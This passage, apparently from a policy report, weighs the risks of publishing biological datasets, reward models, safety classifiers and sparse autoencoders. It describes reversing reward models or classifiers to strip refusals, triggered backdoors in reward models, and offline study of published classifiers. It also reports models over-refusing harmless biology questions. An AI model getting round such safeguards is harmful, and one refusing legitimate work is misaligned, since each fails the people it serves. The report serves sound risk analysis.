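| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Viral genomes and protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outdoors or avoid detection | Measurements of how well a virus binds to different animals' tissues |
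| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat | Transmission rates linked to particular variants |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Sequences of variants shown to spread more easily |

BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would become stricter at each level above it. Data providers could limit how much each user downloads, or plant realistic but biologically impossible sequences that reveal a leak when someone uses them. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive only checked results. They could not take away the weights of a model trained there on high-hazard data, because the weights might carry the same capability as the data.

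Data controls would be a substantial change for biology. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the AI tools for biology classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, and a tool's potential for misuse was not correlated with how easily people could get it. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), stresses that the restrictions should be narrow and that governments should regularly reassess them.

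The proposal focuses on new data, because nobody can withdraw data already in public databases. Yassif, of the nonprofit NTI, likewise argues for managing access to the very large datasets that researchers will generate to train future models. For AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to each tool's risk. It also asks funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable procedures. Without such help, access controls could favor scientists at rich institutions, who can more easily prove their credentials and pay for secure facilities.

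Open sharing can also save lives in an emergency. A post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the data-level proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists began designing vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exception should cover the new virus once officials recognize the outbreak, but that may take weeks. It also might not cover data on related viruses, which scientists could need just as urgently. The exception would work better if the rules named somebody who could open both kinds of data within hours.

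A harder problem is that the proposal's higher levels depend on the untested assumption that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important for teaching a model dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn the dangerous skills in the same way, restricting only the measurements would achieve little. Governments would then also have to consider restricting viral genomes, which health agencies share to track outbreaks and update vaccines.

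## Reward models and other scorers

A hazardous dataset can teach a model a dangerous skill directly. A reward model's role in training is less direct, because it only scores another model's answers. Other scorers include programs that check code and chat models that grade essays against a list of criteria. A scorer doesn't write answers of its own, so it is usually one of the safest things a developer could publish, though there are important exceptions.

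### From pairs of answers to a score

Developers usually start by asking people, or another model, to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for learning from these choices, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the chance that answer A beats answer B:

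> P(A beats B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, A has an 88% chance. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce a penalty on each pair:

> penalty = log(1 + e^(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer))

The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. After training on thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

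The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-n* selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses them to change the generator's weights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an early version at OpenAI. Training for the score alone led to gibberish, so they subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

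> reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With this reward, the ideal result of training is a model in which

> new probability is proportional to original probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the original model gives a particular answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer scores 5β higher than all the others. Its odds rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so the trained model gives it about 13% of the time. An answer that the original model would never give still has a probability of zero after training, because zero multiplied by 148 is zero.

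### The argument that a scorer is harmless

The argument for publishing scorers freely goes roughly like this:

1. A scorer outputs only a number.
2. A number contains no instructions for causing harm.
3. What an attacker lacks is instructions.
4. Therefore a scorer does not help an attacker.

This is true of someone who has only the scorer. If they ask a reward model how to grow a virus, they get a number, such as 2.7, rather than instructions.

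However, the weights of a reward model can be used for more than scoring. Developers normally make a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a score. A reward model made from Mythos 5 would contain most of Mythos 5, so a recipient could probably turn it back into a text generator by training a new final layer. Its developer should protect it as carefully as the original weights. This problem doesn't arise when the starting model was already public, as with the many open reward models made from Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

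Scores can also reveal content if someone collects enough of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder". These answers came from a scorer, without a generator. But this kind of search quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion two-token answers, and a laboratory protocol is hundreds of tokens long.

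The argument's main weakness is the third premise. Anyone with an open-weight chat model can generate as many sets of instructions as they like. Most of the instructions for a difficult task will be wrong. A person without expertise may have no idea which ones are right, but could use a good scorer to identify them.

### What a scorer adds to a weak generator

Suppose each sample from a generator succeeds with probability p. The chance that n samples include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and a perfect scorer would always find a success when there is one.

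| Chance that one sample succeeds | With 100 samples and a perfect scorer | With 1,000 samples and a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, adding a scorer turns a generator that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. In the bottom row, even a perfect scorer is useless because the generator produces no successful outputs for it to select.

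Real scorers make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of samples succeed and that a scorer flags 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 10,000 samples, it flags 90 of the 100 successes and 990 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged samples, or about 8%, are real successes.

Whether 8% is useful depends on how long it takes to test a sample. If each test takes a week in a laboratory, finding a success would take an average of 100 weeks when choosing samples at random, but about 12 when testing only flagged ones. A hacker can often run the code to see whether it works, so a scorer with this error rate would add little.

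Running the same scorer several times may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of answers are right, but most of the wrong ones pass a check more than half the time. After one check, 56% of the accepted answers are right. Taking a majority vote over many checks lowers this to 50%, because wrong answers that usually pass one check almost always pass the vote.

The effect of a single check is easier to see in terms of odds:

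> odds that a flagged sample is a success = odds before scoring × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

In the laboratory example, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99. The scorer multiplies them by 9, which gives 1 to 11. It follows that a scorer transfers dangerous capability only when two conditions hold:

- **The generator can reach the dangerous answer.** On average, a success appears once in every 1/p samples, so the actor must be able to afford roughly that many.
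- **The scorer judges the answer better than the actor could.** A virologist who can already spot 90% of the good protocols with 10% false alarms would only save some reading time. A novice who had been choosing at random would improve their odds ninefold, although they would still have to carry out the protocol.

The false-alarm rate may be higher than 10% for a weak generator. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs, scored them with a basic set of tests, and checked the programs that passed against a much more thorough set. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the basic tests and still be wrong. As a result, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. When the researchers also added a penalty for each wrong program that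 passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the scores. The researchers tested five small models on mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning often made the models more likely to succeed on the first try, but the share of problems they could solve within 256 tries fell by half a percentage point on average.

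The researchers then added worked solutions from a stronger model, for about 20 problems in each of three rounds of training. The share of problems that the models could solve within 256 tries rose by 9.8 points from start to finish. So a developer shouldn't assume that a scorer is safe to disclose because today's open-weight models always fail the task. Somebody with a few expert solutions may be able to get a model started, and the scorer can then provide much of the remaining training.

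### What happens when someone reverses a score

A scorer that identifies the best answers can also be used to find the worst. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI did this by accident while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful tone. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however the story began. The researchers noticed only after training had finished.

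*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, describes the second case by reproducing a 2022 paper by Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company whose AI system designs possible drugs. The system normally rewards molecules for their predicted effect on a disease and penalizes them for predicted toxicity. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a security conference about how such technology could be misused. To find out, the team deliberately made the system reward toxicity instead.

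In less than six hours, the system generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the system predicted would be more toxic. The team withheld details of its method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

The 2022 case is more serious because it comes much closer to meeting both conditions for transferring capability. The 2019 scorer had learned what raters disliked, but anybody can recognize obscene text, so the reversed scorer added no expertise. The 2022 scorer estimated how a molecule would affect the body, which a person usually can't tell from its structure, and the generator could already produce dangerous molecules. Because the toxicity penalty was meant to make drugs safer, a developer might well publish a component like it without thinking of it as hazardous.

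There are good reasons not to exaggerate the result. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested the molecules, and argues that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a system but did not establish how toxic these molecules are. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons as unreasonable, remarking that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This marginal-risk argument is fairly convincing when applied to a small group, which would struggle to make even a known agent, but weaker for a state with its own chemists and laboratories.

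Reversing the score of an ordinary reward model for a chatbot would be much less serious. Many of these models give low scores to answers that help with harmful requests, so someone could reverse the score and train a chatbot to comply. They could use a safety classifier the same way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss. The company rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and the copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero. But this kind of reward only needs to distinguish helping from refusing, so it doesn't teach the model any virology, and there are other easy ways to remove refusals from an open-weight model.

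### Specialist graders and training environments

A general reward model is a poor guide to whether dangerous technical advice is correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how much such models rely on superficial features like wordiness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. An attacker who used one of these models to choose among laboratory protocols might end up with the longest one, whether or not it was correct.

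Specialist scorers can be much more accurate, especially for hacking. Security students practice on capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the answer instantly and almost never accepts a wrong one. Developers call such a task, combined with tools and an automatic checker, a *reinforcement learning environment*. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents an environment with 658 of these exercises. Training on just 486 successful attempts improved models' scores on three hacking benchmarks by up to 9.9 percentage points. The researchers also built a tool that creates new exercises from public material in minutes, a job that used to take experts weeks.

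Wallace and colleagues found less improvement when they trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks it never succeeded without hints. Most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in working with tools, which may be why a little more training did not help much.

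They also estimated that the model would need about 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of open-source software for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network.

In biology, the malicious fine-tuning improved scores substantially, but mostly by removing refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser better. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with training data made specifically for that skill.

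These results are reassuring about gpt-oss, but they are weaker evidence about models that are much better at hacking, such as Claude Mythos Preview. A scorer becomes more valuable as the generator improves, until the generator seldom needs one.

Finding out whether a biology protocol works means doing the experiment, so biology has no equivalent of the capture-the-flag checker and researchers have to use substitutes. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) describes an automatic grader for written protocols. A protocol gets a high score only if its structure, level of detail and meaning meet the grader's requirements. The researchers used these scores to train a model to write better protocols. Such a grader can catch a missing or misplaced step, but it might easily approve a protocol that reads well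 and fails in the lab.

Other substitutes predict results directly. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a review of how to assess such research before it begins, describes models that increasingly predict outcomes researchers once had to find by trial and error in the lab. A model that helps choose the best antibody against a virus could also help someone choose changes that benefit the virus. As in the Urbina case, the same scorer produces both the useful prediction and the harmful one.

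Even a very accurate scorer can pose little risk when published if similar ones are easy to get. Checkers for hacking exercises are excellent, but many are already public and anyone can make more. Publishing another adds little risk, and it can help defenders train models to find flaws that need fixing. A reliable grader for work with dangerous pathogens would be much harder to replace. *SARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning without answer keys, describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in subjects where no automatic check exists. If a company paid virologists to write a detailed grader, publishing it would remove that bottleneck for everyone else. Publishing the answer key to a private virology test raises the same concern.

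Wallace and colleagues give some evidence that this expertise is scarce, noting that assembling some of their biology datasets probably required more expertise than a novice would have. The attacker they imagined could spend millions of dollars on computing, had strong technical skills and could collect suitable data. An attacker with the money and machine-learning skills but no biologists would benefit most from a published grader.

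### What people do with open reward models

Most open reward models are general-purpose, and people mainly use them for ordinary development work. Malik and colleagues say they are used to train chatbots, filter training data and choose among several answers. The same team made RewardBench 2 so that developers could compare reward models before using them. The original RewardBench, from 2024, had become a poor guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots.

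RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for example to test chat models as judges in *Beyond Rubrics*.

The results suggest that an attacker gains almost nothing from another general reward model. The best reward model, from the Chinese company Skywork, scored 84.1% with only 8 billion weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary chat model told to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. Small scorers have also improved quickly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly more than Skywork's earlier model with 27 billion weights.

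Malik and colleagues also tested how well a benchmark score predicts usefulness. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to a range of questions. Reward models that did well on RewardBench 2 usually chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. The benchmark score predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. When they trained a chatbot with 17 of the reward models, the results were much worse if the reward model and the chatbot came from different starting models. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than simply download it.

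If this also applies to specialist scorers, an attacker who downloaded one could immediately use it to choose among answers, but might have trouble training an unrelated model with it. Publishing the recipe and the expert ratings could then be riskier than publishing the scorer alone. But the evidence comes from training only one fairly small chatbot on general skills, so this is far from certain.

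The main public benefit of open reward models is that people can audit them. A reward model shows more directly than a finished chatbot which answers its developer's training encourages. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every token as an answer to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" and found that terms for several groups of people, including Black people and Jews, ranked very low. They suspect that training against offensive text had taught the reward models to penalize any mention of these groups. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might learn to avoid mentioning them, and its users would have trouble working out why.

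*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced other preferences to the language models that the reward models were built on. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical preference data. An auditor who saw only the preference data would therefore miss part of what the reward model encourages.

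Auditors can also look for faults that someone has planted. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that a tampered reward model could reverse its preferences whenever a secret trigger appears in the text. It also describes a method for finding small changes in wording that flip a reward model's choice without changing the meaning. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an auditor must have the weights or work on the developer's machines. An auditor who scores every token needs only the scores, which a developer could provide through an API, even for a reward model made from weights it wants to keep private.

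## Safety classifiers

Like a reward model, a safety classifier reads text and can score it, but the score measures whether the text breaks a rule, not how good it is. Developers mostly run classifiers while people are using the main model. If a classifier flags an exchange, the surrounding software can block it, pass it to a weaker model or send it to a person for review.

A classifier also differs from a refusal trained into the main model's own weights, though the two are easy to confuse from the outside. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) added filters to commercial models and measured the gap between how often the combined systems intervened on risky biology questions and on matched harmless ones. Two of the six combinations seemed to work well, but both used Claude Opus, and Anthropic's built-in safeguards already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points. One added filter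 left that gap unchanged, and the other narrowed it by 4.3 points.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

A classifier has four parts that a developer can publish or withhold separately: a policy, training examples, a trained model and a threshold.

The policy states in ordinary language what people may and may not ask for. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's policy allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the chemical weapons treaty.

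The developer then needs examples of both harmful and harmless content. People can label them by hand, or a language model can generate them from the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the US company Astroware, describes a policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories, from which the team generated about 1.26 million examples. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless requests with the same vocabulary, so that the classifier would not simply react to alarming words.

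The developer usually makes the classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model on these examples. Astroware's smaller version took eight hours to train on two high-end processors, which would cost about $64 at $4 per processor-hour. Most of the work is in writing the policy and preparing the examples.

Finally, the developer chooses the threshold, the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds for some of their tests at Anthropic so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

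Some newer classifiers take the written policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which infer the policy from labeled examples without being given its text. An operator can change gpt-oss-safeguard's policy by editing the text, whereas changing a traditional classifier's policy requires retraining it.

### What developers publish and what they keep

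| Classifier | Policy | Training examples | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | Public, fixed categories | Private | Public | None, gives a label |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Public, and users can supply their own | Partly private | Public | Chosen by the user |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Supplied by the user | Private | Public | None, gives a label |
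| Shieldstral (Mistral, 2026) | Supplied by the user | Mostly from public datasets | Public | 0.5, which users can change |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (Anthropic, 2026) | Described in outline | Private | Private | Private, apart from target refusal rates |

Developers release the weights of safety classifiers much more readily than the training examples. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the training data of the guard models it tested, and nearly all of the models used at least some in-house data. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard is an exception, trained on a named dataset of 514,617 examples.

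The public classifiers also mostly cover different harms from the private ones. NVIDIA's policy for one of its guards has 23 categories, including profanity and plagiarism, but none for biological weapons. Shieldstral's makers generated some of its training data from 73 categories, including "Indiscriminate Weapons". By contrast, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology, then a private model called Safety Reasoner to check it against a detailed taxonomy. The company released gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the same approach, but users have to write the biology policy themselves.

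Another reason for Anthropic to keep its classifiers private is that publishing the weights of one of them would give away most of Claude Haiku 4.5, the commercial model that Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned to make it. Their final system also uses a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from the main model's internal activity, so it would be useless to someone who didn't have the main model.

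### Error rates and costs

Public classifiers can miss a lot of harmful content. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 63.6% of harmful requests and 52.5% of harmful answers.

Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into one number, F1:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9% across seven benchmarks, ranging from 98.0% on a set of simple requests to 51.3% on messages from real chatbot users. The smaller HaloGuard averaged 90.9% with less than a tenth as many weights. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that Mistral's classifier and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard tied at 84.9% on a different mix of tests. All these comparisons come from developers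 of competing products.

The benchmarks contain mistakes. One labeled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Astroware's team reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors and judged the benchmark wrong in just over half of them, though the team was applying its own policy, which surely helped its score.

Anthropic's classifiers screen so many ordinary conversations that even a low false-alarm rate matters. Anthropic reports that the first generation wrongly refused 0.38% of harmless queries and the second 0.05%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, wrongful refusals would fall from about 38,000 a day to 5,000. Even if the newer classifier also caught 100 dangerous exchanges a day, they would make up only about 2% of what it blocked.

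An average can also understate how often classifiers flag specialists' harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation flagged 1.5% of harmless questions in one chemistry test but 26% in another with much harder questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

The first generation added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, and the second adds about 1%. Part of the saving comes from using two stages. In one version, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of exchanges to a larger one that cost three times as much to run. The cost, relative to running the larger one on everything, was:

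> 1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 43%

Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because it only triggered a second check. Replacing it with the probe greatly reduced the computing power needed for screening even further, because the probe reuses calculations the main model has already done. For comparison, OpenAI said in 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

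### Who gains from a public classifier

A small company running a chatbot would struggle to collect a million good examples, but it can download a classifier trained on them. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says that Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs a data-center processor. The hardware matters because cost often determines whether a company screens every exchange or only a sample, as Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. (ROOST is a nonprofit that supports open safety tools.)

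ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. Permanence is the main objection to publishing a dangerous model's weights, but it is mostly an advantage for a classifier, because platforms can depend on the classifier without worrying that the supplier will discontinue it.

Publishing the weights also lets outsiders look for errors and bias. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the research company Artificial Analysis ran public classifiers and a few other models on 7,232 prompts and published the instructions it gave them. It worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but anyone can repeat the work. The smaller HaloGuard has an especially serious bias, flagging 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages compared with 16.2% in European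 and Semitic ones. Astroware reported this itself, and speakers of Indian languages can now check whether the next version is better.

Outsiders can measure over-blocking in a closed system too. Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. But outsiders often can't tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible for a refusal. A developer can easily disclose this by returning a code whenever a filter blocks something. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used such codes in *BioTIER*, a test of which biology questions models refuse, and discovered that Google had changed how Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. None of its refusals came from a filter in May, but almost all did in July.

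### Hazards in the examples and the model

A safety classifier's training examples can be more dangerous to disclose than the classifier itself. A classifier that checks only requests can be trained on questions alone, which usually reveal less than answers. But a classifier that also checks answers, as Anthropic's does, needs examples of harmful answers. If those were written by a capable model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, some might contain instructions that work.

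A developer may be able to train a classifier to recognize instructions for growing a dangerous virus without putting correct instructions in the training data, because texts full of technical errors might work almost as well. It is unclear how much less accurate this would make the classifier. General classifiers hardly need dangerous technical information in their training data. To make some of Shieldstral's examples, Mistral had a language model rewrite safe text into text that broke a rule. One result was a remark encouraging arson, which requires no expertise to write.

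A published classifier also lets an attacker study it offline, where the developer cannot watch or intervene.

### Does open design work without a key?

Supporters of publication can appeal to a long tradition in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Modern ciphers are public, and they are stronger because many people have looked for flaws in them. Camille François, who runs ROOST, made a similar case to Ponak for openness in safety tools.

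A cipher whose design is public still has a secret key. A typical key is one of at least 10^38 possibilities, and a user who loses one can instantly generate another without changing the design. A classifier has no equivalent of a key. Its weights and threshold fully determine what it flags, so someone with both has the whole system. The developer can train a replacement, but this takes much longer than changing a key, and a new model trained on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

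A classifier that reads its policy at run time comes closer to having a key, because an operator can keep the policy private and change it by editing a sentence. The policy is a weak key, though, because anybody can guess most of what a policy on biological weapons forbids. Ponak also notes that nobody yet knows how faithfully these models follow the policy they receive rather than what they learned about safety in training. To the extent that they rely on their training, the published weights already reveal what they will do.

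The case for keeping a classifier private seems stronger when it guards against catastrophic misuse. Ciphers improved because many people tested them, but a developer can get much of that benefit without publishing a classifier by inviting people to test it on the developer's servers. Few companies run a model that could help with a biological weapon, so the developer could share a specialized classifier with them directly. Publication makes more sense for classifiers that catch harassment or hate speech, because thousands of small platforms need them and one missed message does limited harm.

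### Publishing categories and restricting prompts

A developer can keep its classifier private and still tell the public what the classifier blocks. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, show how to do this for biology by dividing the subject into three sets and recommending who should be able to get answers in each.

| Set | Example of its contents | Who should get answers | Prompts in the test |
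|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Nobody except vetted safety testers | 249 |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists | 149 |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky topics | Everyone | 144 |

Fifteen experts wrote the 542 prompts. The paper describes the sets and their purpose, but organizations must request the full collection and have a legitimate reason to use it. A biologist can therefore see and dispute which kinds of questions count as dangerous without anyone publishing hundreds of carefully written examples.

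Even a category's name can reveal too much when published with results. Most of the 52 models answered every question in one theme of the highest-risk set. Marshall and colleagues call that theme only "CA-1", because naming it would have shown readers where nearly every company's safeguards are weakest.

In the same test, models both answered risky prompts and refused harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, the most of any model, but also 23.7% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the risky prompts. Refusing more risky prompts doesn't always mean refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky prompts to 73.5%, and it answered almost as many harmless ones as before. The test measures whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct, so it can't show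 how much an attacker would have learned.

A developer could publish the categories its classifier covers, who may ask about each one, and the classifier's false positive and false negative rates. Outside testers would still need the test prompts to check those rates.

### Classifiers shipped with open weights

Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish a classifier with them. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable, but point out that anyone running the model can trivially disable them.

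A safety classifier helps only if the deployer chooses to use it. A company that hosts an open-weight model controls the software around it, so its customers can't turn the classifier off. Adding one could improve safety substantially, because the best open-weight model in the BioTIER test, gpt-oss-120b, refused only 47.1% of the prompts it should have. Specialized tools for hosts are also appearing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites work from October by the research company Goodfire on monitors for detecting the use of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for hacking.

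Safety classifiers may stop a novice who depends on hosted services, if every convenient host uses them. They won't stop someone who can run the model on their own hardware. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test the model with its classifiers turned off.

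## Sparse autoencoders

The linear probe in Anthropic's newest classifier system reads a single property, harmfulness, from a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to rewrite that activity as a list of all the concepts that seem to be present. Companies publish SAEs for open-weight models but keep those for their closed models private. An SAE would probably be of little use to an attacker in either case, though for different reasons.

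### From activity to features

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the vector x. The model's computation is hard to read directly because individual neurons (the small units that do the computing) often respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, *superposition*. A model may represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, so the concepts have to overlap.

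An SAE tries to separate them. Its encoder computes a list of features, f:

> f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

W_e is a table of learned weights, b_e is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features:

> rebuilt x = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a feature's direction, the pattern of activity that the feature adds. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a penalty:

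> penalty = squared error in the rebuilt x + λ × number of active features

The number λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Developers often penalize the sum of the feature values instead, or keep only the few largest values.

Suppose a layer has just two numbers and an SAE has learned three features, with b_d equal to zero.

| Feature | How the encoder computes it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
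| Virology | ReLU(x₁) | (1, 0) |
| French | ReLU(x₂ − 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| Cooking | ReLU(−0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂) | (−1, −1) |

If x is (3, 0.2), the virology feature is 3 and the other two are zero. The decoder rebuilds x as (3, 0), a squared error of 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. Without the French feature's offset, the SAE would have rebuilt x perfectly but used two features, for a penalty of 0.2. Ignoring the faint trace of French therefore gives the lower penalty. If x is (−2, −2), only the cooking feature is active and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts, although the SAE would misread a text about both virology and cooking.

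Real SAEs are much larger. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SAEs for a model with 8 billion weights, in which x has 4,096 numbers. Each SAE has about 65,000 features and keeps at most 50 or 100 of them active for any token. SAEs don't reproduce all of the model's activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several on one layer of Google's small Gemma 2 model. One with about 38 active features left 23% of the variation in activity unexplained, and a larger one with about 118 left 12%.

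### Labels and steering

Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats such a label as a hypothesis. The label should predict whether new passages will activate the feature, including passages that nearly match the concept.

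Researchers can also change a feature while the model is running, which they call *steering*:

> new x = x + α × feature direction

In the example above, adding three times the French direction to (3, 0.2) gives (3, 3.2), and the French feature rises from 0 to 3. A real model steered like this might keep discussing virology, but in French. A negative α suppresses a feature. When a Qwen model slipped into Chinese while answering in English, the Qwen team found an active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English.

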